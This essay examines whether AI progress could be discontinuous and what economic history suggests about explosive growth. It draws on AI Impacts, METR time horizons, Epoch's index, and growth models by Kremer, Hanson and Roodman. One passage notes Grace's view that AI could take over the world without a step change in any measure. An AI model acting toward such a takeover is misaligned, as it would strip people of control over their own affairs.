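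The size of the jump made by the ship *Great Eastern* depends heavily on the trend it is compared with. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which puts it some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. However, the size of British warships had been growing hyperbolically, and on that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. Ships on the same curve would have reached unlimited size by the late 1860s, but about forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship than the *Great Eastern*.

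The count excludes first appearances, which is its most serious gap for anyone interested in a qualitative leap. For example, AI Impacts' record of aeroplane speeds begins with the first powered flight in 1903, so it can't show the change from no aeroplanes to some. The only jump in that record worth more than ten years of progress came in 1956.

A broader measure can sometimes show such a change. People had sent objects into the air before the first balloons, so there was an earlier trend in altitude to compare balloons with. A balloon that reached 4,000 metres in 1784 was about a thousand years ahead of that trend. This supports AI Impacts' view that an important new ability should show up in some older measure. But the balloon isn't among the ten robust cases, because the earlier record is too uncertain. AI Impacts also acknowledges that it may not have looked properly at very broad measures.

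### Reasons AI might be an exception

A low base rate wouldn't matter if AI had some unusual feature that made jumps likely. One candidate is a single simple algorithm behind all intelligence, which would give whoever discovered it most of the benefit at once. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things and jumps are still rare. If modern neural networks already contain the algorithm, developers mostly need to add computing power, which they can do gradually. The reply is reasonable as a statement about averages, but a self-sustaining nuclear reaction is also a simple idea, and it led to the largest jump in the table.

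Extra hardware could also matter because developers can copy a finished AI onto every computer they have. The world might then go from no human-level systems to millions in a few weeks. AI Impacts compares this with a new audio player, which also spreads to many machines but replaces a slightly worse player on each. Copying multiplies the effect of a jump in quality, but it doesn't create a jump when each version is only a little better than the last.

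AI abilities could also jump if an AI were nearly useless until it gained one last component. Half the critical mass of uranium won't produce a nuclear explosion, and half a word processor is no use to a writer. But most technologies still work with a part missing, only badly. Language models have followed this pattern so far, as Copilot's early sales show.

A related argument is that uneven skills could cause jumps. A driverless car has to be good enough at every part of driving before it can replace a driver, and by then it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could improve suddenly. AI Impacts answers that people can usually use a machine's strengths earlier, as drivers already do with satellite navigation. It admits that this doesn't work for every skill. For example, a human driver can't use the quick reactions of a computer that steers badly.

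Finally, steady technical progress might cross a point where a technology suddenly becomes much more useful. Suppose guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets exceeded 500 metres a second. AI Impacts expects that manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so the better gun would cost much more and value for money would hardly jump. Nuclear weapons fit this, since they were extremely expensive at first. But the argument requires people to know where the threshold is. Physicists discovered nuclear fission less than seven years before the first bomb, and nobody had been investing in it before the discovery.

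### The dispute over emergent abilities

Whether developers can predict a threshold became a central question about language models in 2022. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extending the smaller models' results. For example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic with two- or three-digit numbers until they had 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and then their scores rose sharply.

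Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They pointed out that the arithmetic test gave no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. When they gave partial credit, the scores of GPT-3 models rose smoothly with size. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities in a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing or nearly so. By choosing a harsh enough rule, they could make ordinary image-recognition networks appear to have emergent abilities too.

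A simple calculation reproduces the effect. If a model must get every step of a multi-step task right and its mistakes are independent, its chance of success is its accuracy per step raised to the power of the number of steps.

| Accuracy per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 50 steps | Success on 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | almost 0% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% | almost 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 0.7% |
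| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 61% |

Between the first row and the third, accuracy per step rises by only nine percentage points, but the success rate on a 50-step task rises from 0.5% to 61%. Steady improvement on single steps therefore looks like a sudden new ability to a customer who needs the whole task done.

Schaeffer and colleagues therefore made a good case that many of these jumps were predictable, and Wei and colleagues had already noticed that smaller models' predictions were improving while their test scores stayed flat. But this doesn't show that the jumps were unimportant. Someone who asks for a sum wants the right number, and an answer with three correct digits out of four may be useless.

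Parts of a model can change abruptly even when its average performance improves smoothly. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied small language models during training. Within a short stretch of training, the models developed a mechanism for continuing repeated patterns and became much better at using earlier parts of a text. The overall error curve showed only a small bump.

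### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, uses a measure that avoids part of this problem by varying the length of the tasks. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, researchers estimate how long skilled people need for each of a large set of software tasks. They then work out an AI system's 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which it would succeed half the time. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are for people, so an AI system with an eight-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for eight hours.

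In the simple model above, if an AI's error rate per step falls to a tenth of what it was, the length of task it can finish half the time grows about tenfold. Its time horizon can therefore grow steadily while its success rate on any particular long task rises sharply from near zero.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025), the first paper on the measure, found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The latest figure in the table comes from METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon now doubles faster, roughly every 3.6 months.

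| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | about 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | by October 2026 | about a work week |

METR changed its set of tasks along the way, so the rows aren't perfectly comparable. The most abrupt step is from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, a rise from 5 to 12 hours, or about 1.3 doublings, in only two and a half months. At the old rate of one doubling every seven months, this is nearly nine months of progress, so the discontinuity is about six months. At the recent rate, it is about two months. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the estimate for Opus 4.6 has a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.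 Even this discontinuity may therefore be noise.

A doubling time of 3.6 months instead of seven is a much clearer change, since it means growth of about tenfold a year instead of about 3.3-fold. The time horizons therefore show a steeper slope but no convincing jump.

However, a measure that grows this fast would almost never jump far enough to meet AI Impacts' thresholds, so we can learn very little from the absence of such a jump. Ten years of progress in sailing ships was a small improvement. When the horizon grows tenfold a year, a jump worth ten years of progress would make it ten billion times longer, taking AI from a week of work to about 200 million years of it.

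The individual horizons are also less certain than their growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that one plausible error could raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. Long tasks are a particular weakness. Of the 228 tasks in the set that METR (2026) introduced in January, 31 took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. By May it was warning that readings above 16 hours were unreliable, which is one reason it added longer tasks in November.

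A tenfold increase in task length doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A modest improvement could take a model from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks and look like a leap.

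Ramez Naam thinks the whole picture is misleading because real work is messier than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimated benchmark horizons with internal data from OpenAI and Google. For an 80% success rate, the benchmark trend gives 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure for real work, so OpenAI's figure must be about 12 minutes. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied. His benchmark figure is an estimate from other test scores, and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. Those problems could explain part of a gap this wide, but probably not most of it.

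METR found a similar weakness on tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So the steep slope fits work with checkable answers much better than work in general.

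### Epoch's capability index

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several curves to see which best predicted later scores. A pair of straight lines did best, one for ordinary language models and a steeper one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

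The best scores rose by 6 points a year before reasoning models and by 14 points a year with them, according to Epoch AI's later analysis of data up to September 2026. The trend line also jumped when OpenAI released the first reasoning models on 12 September 2024, from about 132.6 to 137.3. That jump of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the earlier rate, which is a very small discontinuity in AI Impacts' terms. The faster rate soon mattered more, since over two years it adds 16 points more than the old rate would have.

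Since then the index has stayed close to the new line. Epoch gave Google's Gemini 4 Argon a score of 166 in late October, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which tied for first (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch had fitted the line to models released up to June, and it predicted about 167 for that week.

The data leave some doubt about what happened in 2024. Other accelerating curves fit almost as well as the two lines, so growth may have sped up gradually. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI put the acceleration in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out. The fourth measure in Epoch's comparison, a test that allows only five attempts at a program and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The measures that accelerated rely heavily on mathematics and programming.

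The size of a jump is also hard to measure. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that, unlike the Celsius scale, no measure of AI has units of constant size. A gain of five points might be a small improvement at one level and a transformation at another. The same models lie near a straight line on Epoch's index and an exponential curve on METR's. We can compare when models reached a given score, but we can't infer the size of a leap in ability from the size of a jump in score.

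New abilities can also appear while the index stays on its trend line. In July 2026, Epoch introduced a test in which models repeatedly play a complicated board game, and *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reported that AI struggled to learn from experience. Three later models, two from Google and one from Anthropic, were the first to improve substantially over ten games, and they improved almost as much as people did, according to Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*. In six months, the best models also went from struggling to win another game, *Slay the Spire*, to winning over 90% of the time.

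An AI that improves at one game is doing much less than one that learns a job and shares the lessons with its other copies. But a qualitative leap would begin with this kind of change, which barely shows in a broad average.

### Sudden effects from smooth trends

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic shows how gradual progress can have an abrupt result. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner six years later. If it had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been only slightly ahead of the trend for ships. Instead, aeroplanes got faster for 16 years before they had the range to cross. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across about four times as fast as the best liner, so the transatlantic speed record reflected all those years of improvement at once.

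Steady gains in AI's reliability may have a sudden effect, as steady gains in range did for aeroplanes. METR finds that AI systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. But as long as a person has to spend an hour checking each result, a firm can't finish more tasks than its staff have hours. If checks become unnecessary, the limit is the number of computers. Output would then rise abruptly, even if the error rate had fallen smoothly.

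People can sometimes see such a threshold coming. Grace notes that a missile that is unpowered for most of its flight must travel at several thousand miles an hour to cross the Atlantic. Anyone who compared the speeds of rockets and aeroplanes in the early 1950s could have predicted a huge jump as soon as rockets had the range. For AI, people could similarly track error rates on single steps and work out how low they must be before people stop checking. Forecasting is still difficult when growth is this fast. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of the year. By November the longest time horizon was about a work week, near the top of her likely range.

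Crossing many separate thresholds can have a fairly smooth total effect. METR expects time horizons to differ between kinds of work by several orders of magnitude. If they differ by a factor of a thousand and all grow tenfold a year, the last kind of work will reach a given horizon three years after the first. Each occupation might then change suddenly while growth in world output sped up over several years.

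This averaging does not protect against a single ability with very large consequences. Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, thought that AI could take over the world without a step change in any measure, although she considered a takeover more likely with one. Only one country had nuclear weapons in 1945, even though they were not clearly better value than conventional explosives, and an index of military value for money might have shown nothing unusual that year.

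## What long-run economic history shows about acceleration

The world economy's growth rate has risen about a hundredfold since people began to farm. Davidson reports that gross world product first grew faster than 0.03% a year around 5000 BC, faster than 0.3% around 1400 and faster than 3% shortly after 1900. Some people read this record as a few long periods of steady growth with rapid changes between them. Others see a single process that kept speeding up because a larger population produced more ideas. Both readings allow for another acceleration, but they imply different causes and dates for it.

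### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years. Most of the estimates came from the economic historian Brad De Long, who derived them from population size. Hanson's preferred curve combines three exponential processes, which he calls growth modes: hunting, farming and industry. Each mode grows at its own fixed rate from the start but hardly affects the total until it has nearly caught up with the older one. Farmers, for example, multiplied for several thousand years before farming became the dominant mode. The table gives the figures from Hanson's May 2000 revision.

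| Mode | Time to double | Began to dominate | Doublings of output | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 | 152 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | 7.6 | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | more than 9.2 | 144 times |

Hanson measures the speed-up for hunting against the growth of animal brains, which he treats as an even earlier mode. The largest brains doubled in size about every 34 million years.

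To forecast the next growth mode, Hanson assumes its speed-up will resemble one of these three. Dividing the industrial economy's doubling time of 6.3 years by 144, 152 and 246 gives new doubling times of 2.3, 2.1 and 1.3 weeks. Even at 2.3 weeks, within six years of the first noticeable change, the economy would grow by a larger factor than it had in the previous two million years.

The date of the next growth mode is much less certain. If industry lasts for as many doublings as hunting or farming did, it should have ended by 1996. If it lasts for 16 doublings, as brain growth did, the next mode will arrive in 2072. Another way of counting the doublings gives dates from 2067 to 2120.

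Three similar ratios are weak grounds for a forecast of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Even if every speed-up is a random draw from the same distribution, a fourth draw has only a 50% chance of falling between the lowest and highest of the first three. Hanson also fitted a sum of four exponentials, which matches the record almost as well, and with that curve the same method gives doubling times from 18 days to four years.

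Hanson's blog post *Outside View of Singularity* (2008) gives a wider range for the new doubling time, a week to a month, and a vaguer date. It describes the next transition as "perhaps overdue" and says it would be substantially overdue in a century. The change itself would take a few years at most.

In *Economics Of The Singularity*, an IEEE Spectrum article from the same year, Hanson says the last two transitions made growth 60 and 250 times as fast. He applies these ratios to an economy that doubles every 15 years and again gets a doubling time of a week to a month. But dividing 15 years by these ratios gives about three weeks to three months. Starting from the earlier paper's 6.3-year doubling time would give roughly a week to a month.

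The 6.3-year figure now looks too short. Hanson's preferred curve has industry overtaking farming in 2020, which implies growth of about 5.7% a year at that point, halfway between the rates of the two modes. The world economy was actually growing at about 3%. The method worked better for the twentieth century. Using only data up to 1900, Hanson's preferred kind of curve predicted 22-fold growth by 2000 and the sum of four exponentials predicted 35-fold growth, compared with actual growth of 37-fold.

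### More people, more ideas

Hanson's curves show how fast the economy grew but not why. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer tested an explanation in which population and technology drive each other. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, traces part of the idea to Simon Kuznets, who pointed out in 1960 that a larger population contains more geniuses and that everyone can use their discoveries.

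In its simplest form, the model has four steps. L is the population and A is the level of technology.

1. Each person has the same small chance of producing a useful idea, so technology grows at a rate of cL, where c is a constant.
2. Output is A × L^α. The exponent α is less than 1 because the amount of land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less than the last.
3. When people produce more than they need to survive, they raise more children, until output per person falls back to subsistence. Output per person is A/L^(1−α), so it stays constant only if L^(1−α) grows as fast as A.
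4. Population must therefore grow at a rate of cL/(1−α). If k stands for c/(1−α), then dL/dt = kL².

If α is two-thirds, a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports about 3% more people. The larger population produces more ideas, so the next improvement comes sooner.

This is the simplest form of hyperbolic growth. Each doubling takes half as long as the last because 1/L falls by the same amount, k, every year. When the population doubles, 1/L falls halfway to zero. The next doubling covers half of the remaining distance, so it takes half the time. All the doublings together bring 1/L to zero, so they fit into twice the time of the first.

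In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to 2,000 years of population estimates. The curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, a date they evidently chose as a joke.

Kremer's simple model predicts that the population growth rate is proportional to population raised to the power of 1. Using population estimates going back a million years, he estimated that exponent at 1.03 in one test and 1.22 in another. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* reports a similar pattern in De Long's data, with growth rates rising roughly in proportion to the size of the economy.

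Kremer also compared regions that lost contact when the seas rose at the end of the last ice age. Eurasia and Africa together had the most people, followed in order by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. By 1500, the regions ranked in the same order by level of technology. This is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on exact population figures for the distant past, although four regions are a small sample and they differed in other ways.

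The model treats everyone who can share ideas as one population, so it doesn't predict which country will lead. Critics often object that the industrial revolution began in Britain, when China had many times more people. Institutions, coal and trade may all have affected where and when industry began. Britain's lead shows that population explains only part of the history of technology.

### Roodman's model with random shocks

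Kremer's equation produces a smooth curve, but plagues, wars and lucky inventions have repeatedly pushed the real economy off any such path. David Roodman, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, built these accidents into the model. In rough form, his equation is

growth rate = sY^B + δ + a random shock

where Y is gross world product, s and B measure how strongly growth depends on size, and δ allows for decay, such as lost knowledge. A shock affects everything that follows. If a plague halves output, growth also slows, and the next doubling comes later than it would have.

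Roodman's preferred data begin in 10,000 BC, when he assumes that four million people each produced $400 a year in 1990 prices, or $1.6 billion in total. By 2019 the total was $73.6 trillion. He estimates that B is 0.55, so each time the economy doubles, its growth rate should rise by 46% (2^0.55 is 1.46) and the next doubling should take 68% as long. If we ignore shocks and decay, all future doublings fit into about 3.2 times the length of the first. This acceleration is gentler than in Kremer's equation, but output still becomes infinite by a particular date.

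In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) describes 20 simulated histories starting from the same point in 10,000 BC. Output reached infinity before 3000 BC in one and still hadn't done so by AD 5000 in others. When he ran 10,000 simulations, the real economy mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles. Projecting from 2019, the model gives a median date of 2047 for infinite output, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman’s model of economic growth*, Davidson reports that the same model gives a 50% chance of explosive growth by 2043.

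According to the formula, the chance that output never becomes infinite is one in 10^69. That confidence is unwarranted, because neither this figure nor the range of dates allows for the possibility that the formula is wrong. Roodman knows that real output can't be infinite. He takes the result as a sign that an economy of this kind is unstable, so it might boom, or it might collapse if growth destroys something it depends on. He thinks AI is the most plausible cause of a boom.

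The date also depends on the data used. When Roodman included estimates back to a million years ago, the median moved to 2041 with figures for every tenth year after 1950, or 2060 with figures for every year. With the yearly figures, 98% of simulated histories that began a million years ago never took off. When he applied the equation to population instead of output, the median date was 2175.

A harder test of the model is to predict each period using only earlier data. Roodman fitted it to the figures up to 1700 and simulated the next 120 years. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulated results. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though the data used to fit the model by then included the early industrial revolution. Three such high values in a row suggest that industry was a break with the past, as in Hanson's account, rather than an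 ordinary fluctuation.

### Why growth stopped accelerating

If the old pattern had continued, growth would have become explosive long ago. By Davidson's dates, growth took about 6,400 years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, and about 500 years to rise from 0.3% to 3%. If the next tenfold rise had been shorter by the same proportion, growth would have passed 30% in the 1940s. Instead, output per person in the leading economies has grown at about 2% a year since 1900. The blogger Scott Alexander's *1960* says the earlier trend pointed to infinite output in the early twenty-first century until it broke.

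The usual explanation is the *demographic transition*, in which people begin to have fewer children as they become richer. In Kremer's model, extra output always turns into extra people. Davidson thinks this stopped being true in about 1880. The transition happened later in poorer countries, so world population growth did not peak until 1968, at 2.1% a year, and has since halved. Women had about five children each in the early 1950s and about two and a half in the late 2010s. The economist Oded Galor argues that new technology made education more valuable, so parents chose to have fewer children and spend more on each.

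In Kremer's model, more ideas raise output, more output supports more people, and more people produce more ideas. This feedback loop broke once higher output no longer led to more people. Firms could still invest in machines and research, but Davidson argues that this wasn't enough to keep growth accelerating. The number of researchers kept rising, but each further improvement in technology took more research, and the two effects roughly balanced.

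AI could restore the loop if it can do the work of researchers and other workers. Extra output could then pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas and so more output. Parents may prefer two children to eight however rich they are, but a firm has no similar reason to stop buying AI workers while they remain profitable. Davidson concludes that growth would probably start accelerating again.

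However, this explanation of the slowdown undermines Roodman's date. His formula reaches infinity in 2047 because it assumes that growth still depends on the size of the economy as it did before. If the demographic transition changed that, the past curve can't be used to predict when growth will accelerate. The timing would depend on when AI systems can replace most human labour, which can't be predicted from economic history.

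### The case for treating the slowdown as the trend

Vinding's *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* (2021) draws the opposite conclusion from the same slowdown. He points out that growth was in the high percentiles of Roodman's model in nearly every period from 1600 to 1970, but in the low percentiles in every period from 1980 to 2019, and that it tended to fall further over time. He takes this as strong evidence that the model doesn't describe the economy's current path.

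Recent growth has been well below the rate Roodman's model implies. Without shocks or decay, the time left before output becomes infinite is 1/(B × the growth rate). With B at 0.55 and 28 years left in 2019, the model implies growth of about 6.5% that year. The economy had actually doubled since 2000, an average of 3.7% a year.

A comment under the online essay *Hyperbolic growth* makes the related objection that the growth rate fell by almost 50% over the last four doublings of world output, while it had clearly risen over earlier sets of four. With Roodman's value of B, four doublings should have multiplied the growth rate by about 4.6. A difference this large is hard to dismiss as chance.

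Roodman accepts that growth has recently been slower and steadier than his model predicts. He replies that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, and that nobody can yet tell whether this one is permanent or will last about a century. A commenter on his article argues that the failure of Kremer's original model is easy to explain: the model worked until rising incomes stopped leading people to have more children, and Kremer had already adjusted it for that. This explanation is reasonable, but an adjustment made after the trend broke is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

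Most economists side with Vinding. In a survey that Davidson describes, every expert thought it 90% likely that average growth in output per person up to 2100 would be below 5% a year. Their average forecast was 2.1%. But the survey's reminder of past growth covered only the twentieth century, and none of its questions were about explosive growth. The experts rated their own expertise at about six out of ten. So the survey is better evidence of what economists expect if the recent past continues than of how they would judge the case for explosive growth from AI.

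The theory behind the ideas loop also gives a reason to expect slower growth if AI doesn't replace human researchers. Over the past 80 years, the number of researchers grew exponentially, but growth in output per person only held steady. As population growth slows, growth in the number of researchers should slow too. Davidson therefore considers both stagnation and explosive growth plausible this century, depending largely on whether AI can take over researchers' work.

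He also considers what someone who trusts none of these models should think. The growth rate has been steady for more than a century, but it has changed greatly over the past ten thousand years. He thinks someone who doesn't know why it changed shouldn't confidently rule out another change. This is a fair answer to the claim that 30% growth is impossible because it has never happened, but it gives no particular reason to expect such growth soon.

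### How much the ancient figures can support

The dispute assumes that growth was accelerating before the industrial revolution, and Ben Garfinkel doubts that anyone knows this. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, he accepts that growth sped up in the centuries around the industrial revolution but finds almost no evidence that this continued a much older trend. He argues that a single transition from slow to fast growth fits the evidence at least as well. He describes most pre-modern figures as extremely unreliable, and says that Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all seem to come from one source.

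Errors in these figures can create or hide an acceleration. Suppose a historian estimates that a population grew from four million to five million in 5,000 years. If the later figure should have been ten million, the growth rate was about four times as high as the historian thought. Figures in one widely used database have an estimated uncertainty of 100% either way for 10,000 BC and 75% for AD 1.

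Published estimates usually agree to within about 30%, but Roodman notes that historians often copied or adjusted each other's figures, so the estimates don't independently confirm each other. Estimates of output involve further guesswork. De Long calculated output per person in ancient times from population growth, using a relationship he had observed in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Any link between output and growth in his data is therefore partly a result of his method.

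Roodman tested how much errors matter by making the oldest figures nearly three times higher or lower, with smaller changes for later dates. The median date for infinite output moved only to 2043 or 2050, so his result doesn't depend on the overall level of the ancient figures. But he moved them all in the same direction, so the test does little to rule out errors that made steady growth look like acceleration.

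In a comment on Garfinkel's essay, Roodman also argued that Garfinkel had focused too much on whether B equals 1, as in the simplest version of Kremer's model, because growth accelerates towards infinity for any B above zero. This is mathematically correct, but it doesn't rule out a single transition. If growth had been 0.1% a year for thousands of years and then jumped to 2%, a curve fitted to the whole period would also give a B above zero, because the economy was larger after the jump. To distinguish a single jump from gradual acceleration, a historian would need to know whether growth was already rising before the jump, and the data for that period are poor.

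The idea of separate modes has the opposite weakness of resting on very few events. In Hanson and Yudkowsky, Hanson counted no more than three occasions on which improvements in tools had reinforced each other strongly enough to change the growth rate of the world economy. Farming and industry may have had different causes, and calling both transitions doesn't mean that a common law will produce another one on schedule. Hanson suggests that they may share a cause, because each new mode may need an economy of a certain size, density or level of technology. That would explain why transitions are rare, but nobody knows what size would make the next one possible, if there is one.

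In *A note on historical economic growth*, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky thinks the record fits continuous acceleration reasonably well, but he is far from confident. If growth turned out to be a series of separate modes, he would still find a new and faster mode plausible this century, though his case would be somewhat weaker. He adds that the truth could be a mixture, with some periods of acceleration and some sudden changes.

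Garfinkel's criticism weakens the forecasts more than the mechanism. Without reliable ancient data, neither the 2047 date nor the two-week doubling time has much support. But the claim that AI workers could speed up growth depends on AI systems producing ideas much as people do now, which economists can study with modern evidence, without accurate figures for 5000 BC.

### Past cases or underlying causes

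Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about whether to start from records like these. Hanson defends the *outside view*, which means forecasting from similar past cases instead of from the details of the present one. Psychologists have found that this often works better. For instance, people predict more accurately when they will finish their Christmas shopping if they recall when they finished last year than if they imagine each step. Hanson thinks most stories about AI take an *inside view* and rely on many details whose errors quickly accumulate. He expects people to make excuses for treating AI as an exception, as they did for internet companies during the dotcom boom.

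Yudkowsky replies that last year's shopping is a good guide because this year's will be so similar, but AI may differ from farming and industry more than those two differed from each other. He also objects that people choose different past cases and get different answers, which his *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010) calls "reference class tennis". Hanson compares AI with farming and industry and predicts an enormous acceleration. One of his critics compared it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which he said had always been wrong, and predicted no acceleration at all. The outside view gives no rule for choosing between these comparisons.

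Yudkowsky would rather look for the causes behind a curve. He borrows an argument the economist Robert Lucas made in 1976. Economists had observed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. When the American central bank accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect the higher inflation, and the old relationship changed. Lucas concluded that forecasts of a new policy's effects have to start from people's reasons for acting, because the patterns those reasons produce may not last.

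Computer chips are Yudkowsky's main example. Their speed doubled about every 18 months while human engineers designed them. If the engineers themselves ran on the chips, the next doubling would take 18 months, the one after that nine, then four and a half, and the chips' speed would become infinite after 36 months. This is the same arithmetic as in Kremer's model, with faster thinking in place of more people. Yudkowsky doesn't believe the exact numbers, but he finds it much harder to believe that chips would keep doubling every 18 months if their designers could think a million times faster. *The Weak Inside View* (2008) calls this a prediction of a qualitative speed-up rather than an extension of the same graph.

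Hanson answers that anyone can invent new mechanisms and abstractions, so people should first test them on familiar cases with plenty of data. Yudkowsky concedes that complicated models are hard to fit to limited evidence, but he doesn't think the alternative justifies much precision either. One of Hanson's forecasts is that the next growth mode will take between a month and a year to double output, and Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can know this.

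The demographic transition shows that both fitted curves and causal models can fail. Von Foerster's forecast, based on a curve fitted to 2,000 years of population data, failed within a decade because people's decisions about children changed. This is the kind of failure Lucas warned about. But a causal model also failed until Kremer added this change to it, so forecasters who look for causes can still be wrong if they leave out an important one.

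In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson goes beyond past cases and asks what could speed up the whole economy as much as farming and industry did. Farming, mining, energy, transport and construction are each a small share of a rich economy, so even a spectacular improvement in one of them would do little for overall growth. Wages make up about two-thirds of all income, which is why he expects the next growth mode to come from machines that replace human workers. His preferred example is software copies of human brains, because economists already know a lot about how human workers behave.

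Yudkowsky thinks this choice leaves out the most important effects. A developer with enough computing power could run more copies of a mind, but could also make each mind larger, faster or better designed. Yudkowsky expects each of these improvements to bring larger gains than extra copies. If he is right, leaving them out makes Hanson's forecast too low. Hanson replied that every model leaves out something important, and that he had never claimed these effects were negligible.

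## How replacing human labour could make growth accelerate

Economists use a *production function* to describe how an economy turns machines and labour into output. A common one is

Y = A × K^a × L^(1−a)

Y is the value of a year's output. K is capital, meaning machines, buildings and equipment, and L is the number of workers. A is the level of technology, or how much people can make with given amounts of capital and labour. The exponent a, which is between 0 and 1, sets how strongly output depends on capital and is about 0.3 in rich economies.

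If a firm builds a second factory just like its first and hires the same number of people to run it, its output doubles, which matches the formula because 2^0.3 × 2^0.7 = 2. If the firm doubles its machines but hires nobody, output rises by only 23%, since 2^0.3 is 1.23. Davidson's example is handing out laptops. The first ones make people more productive, but eventually nobody is left to use another.

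### Why machines alone can't keep growth going

Suppose people invest a share s of each year's output (Y) in new capital, while a share d of the existing capital (K) wears out. Capital then grows at a rate of sY/K − d. If s is 25%, d is 5%, and a year's output is worth a third of the capital stock (the US ratio was about 0.29 in 2019), capital grows at 25% × 1/3 − 5%, or about 3.3% a year.

This can't last if the number of workers and the technology stay the same. By the time capital has doubled, output has risen by only 23%, so Y/K has fallen from 0.33 to 0.21. Investment then does little more than replace what wears out, so capital grows by only 0.1% a year. Real economies have kept growing because technology improved and the number of workers rose.

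### When machines do every job

If machines can do every job, including building more machines, output no longer depends on the number of people, and doubling the machines doubles output. The production function becomes Y = AK, and the growth rate becomes sA − d. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, describe A as the number of machines one machine can build in a year.

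With the same figures as before, growth is again 3.3% a year, but it no longer fades, even if nobody invents anything and the population stays the same. This is still far from explosive. For growth to reach 30%, A would have to be 1.4, about four times as high, because 25% × 1.4 − 5% = 30%. If A stayed at a third, even an economy that invested all its output would grow at only 28%.

Full automation therefore doesn't guarantee explosive growth. Technology must also improve, or machines must become cheaper. If A rose by 2% a year, it would take 72 years to go from a third to 1.4. Trammell and Korinek expect faster improvement once machines can replace people, because firms would then gain most from making machines better. At present, firms gain most from technology that makes scarce workers more productive.

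Growth could accelerate even if machines are imperfect replacements for people. The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is below 1, the scarce input limits output, however much there is of the other. If it is above 1, enough machines can make up for any shortage of workers, and the economy behaves more and more like Y = AK as machines accumulate. Trammell and Korinek report that the elasticity between capital and labour is at most about 1 today. In nearly all the models they review, growth speeds up dramatically if AI raises this elasticity above 1.

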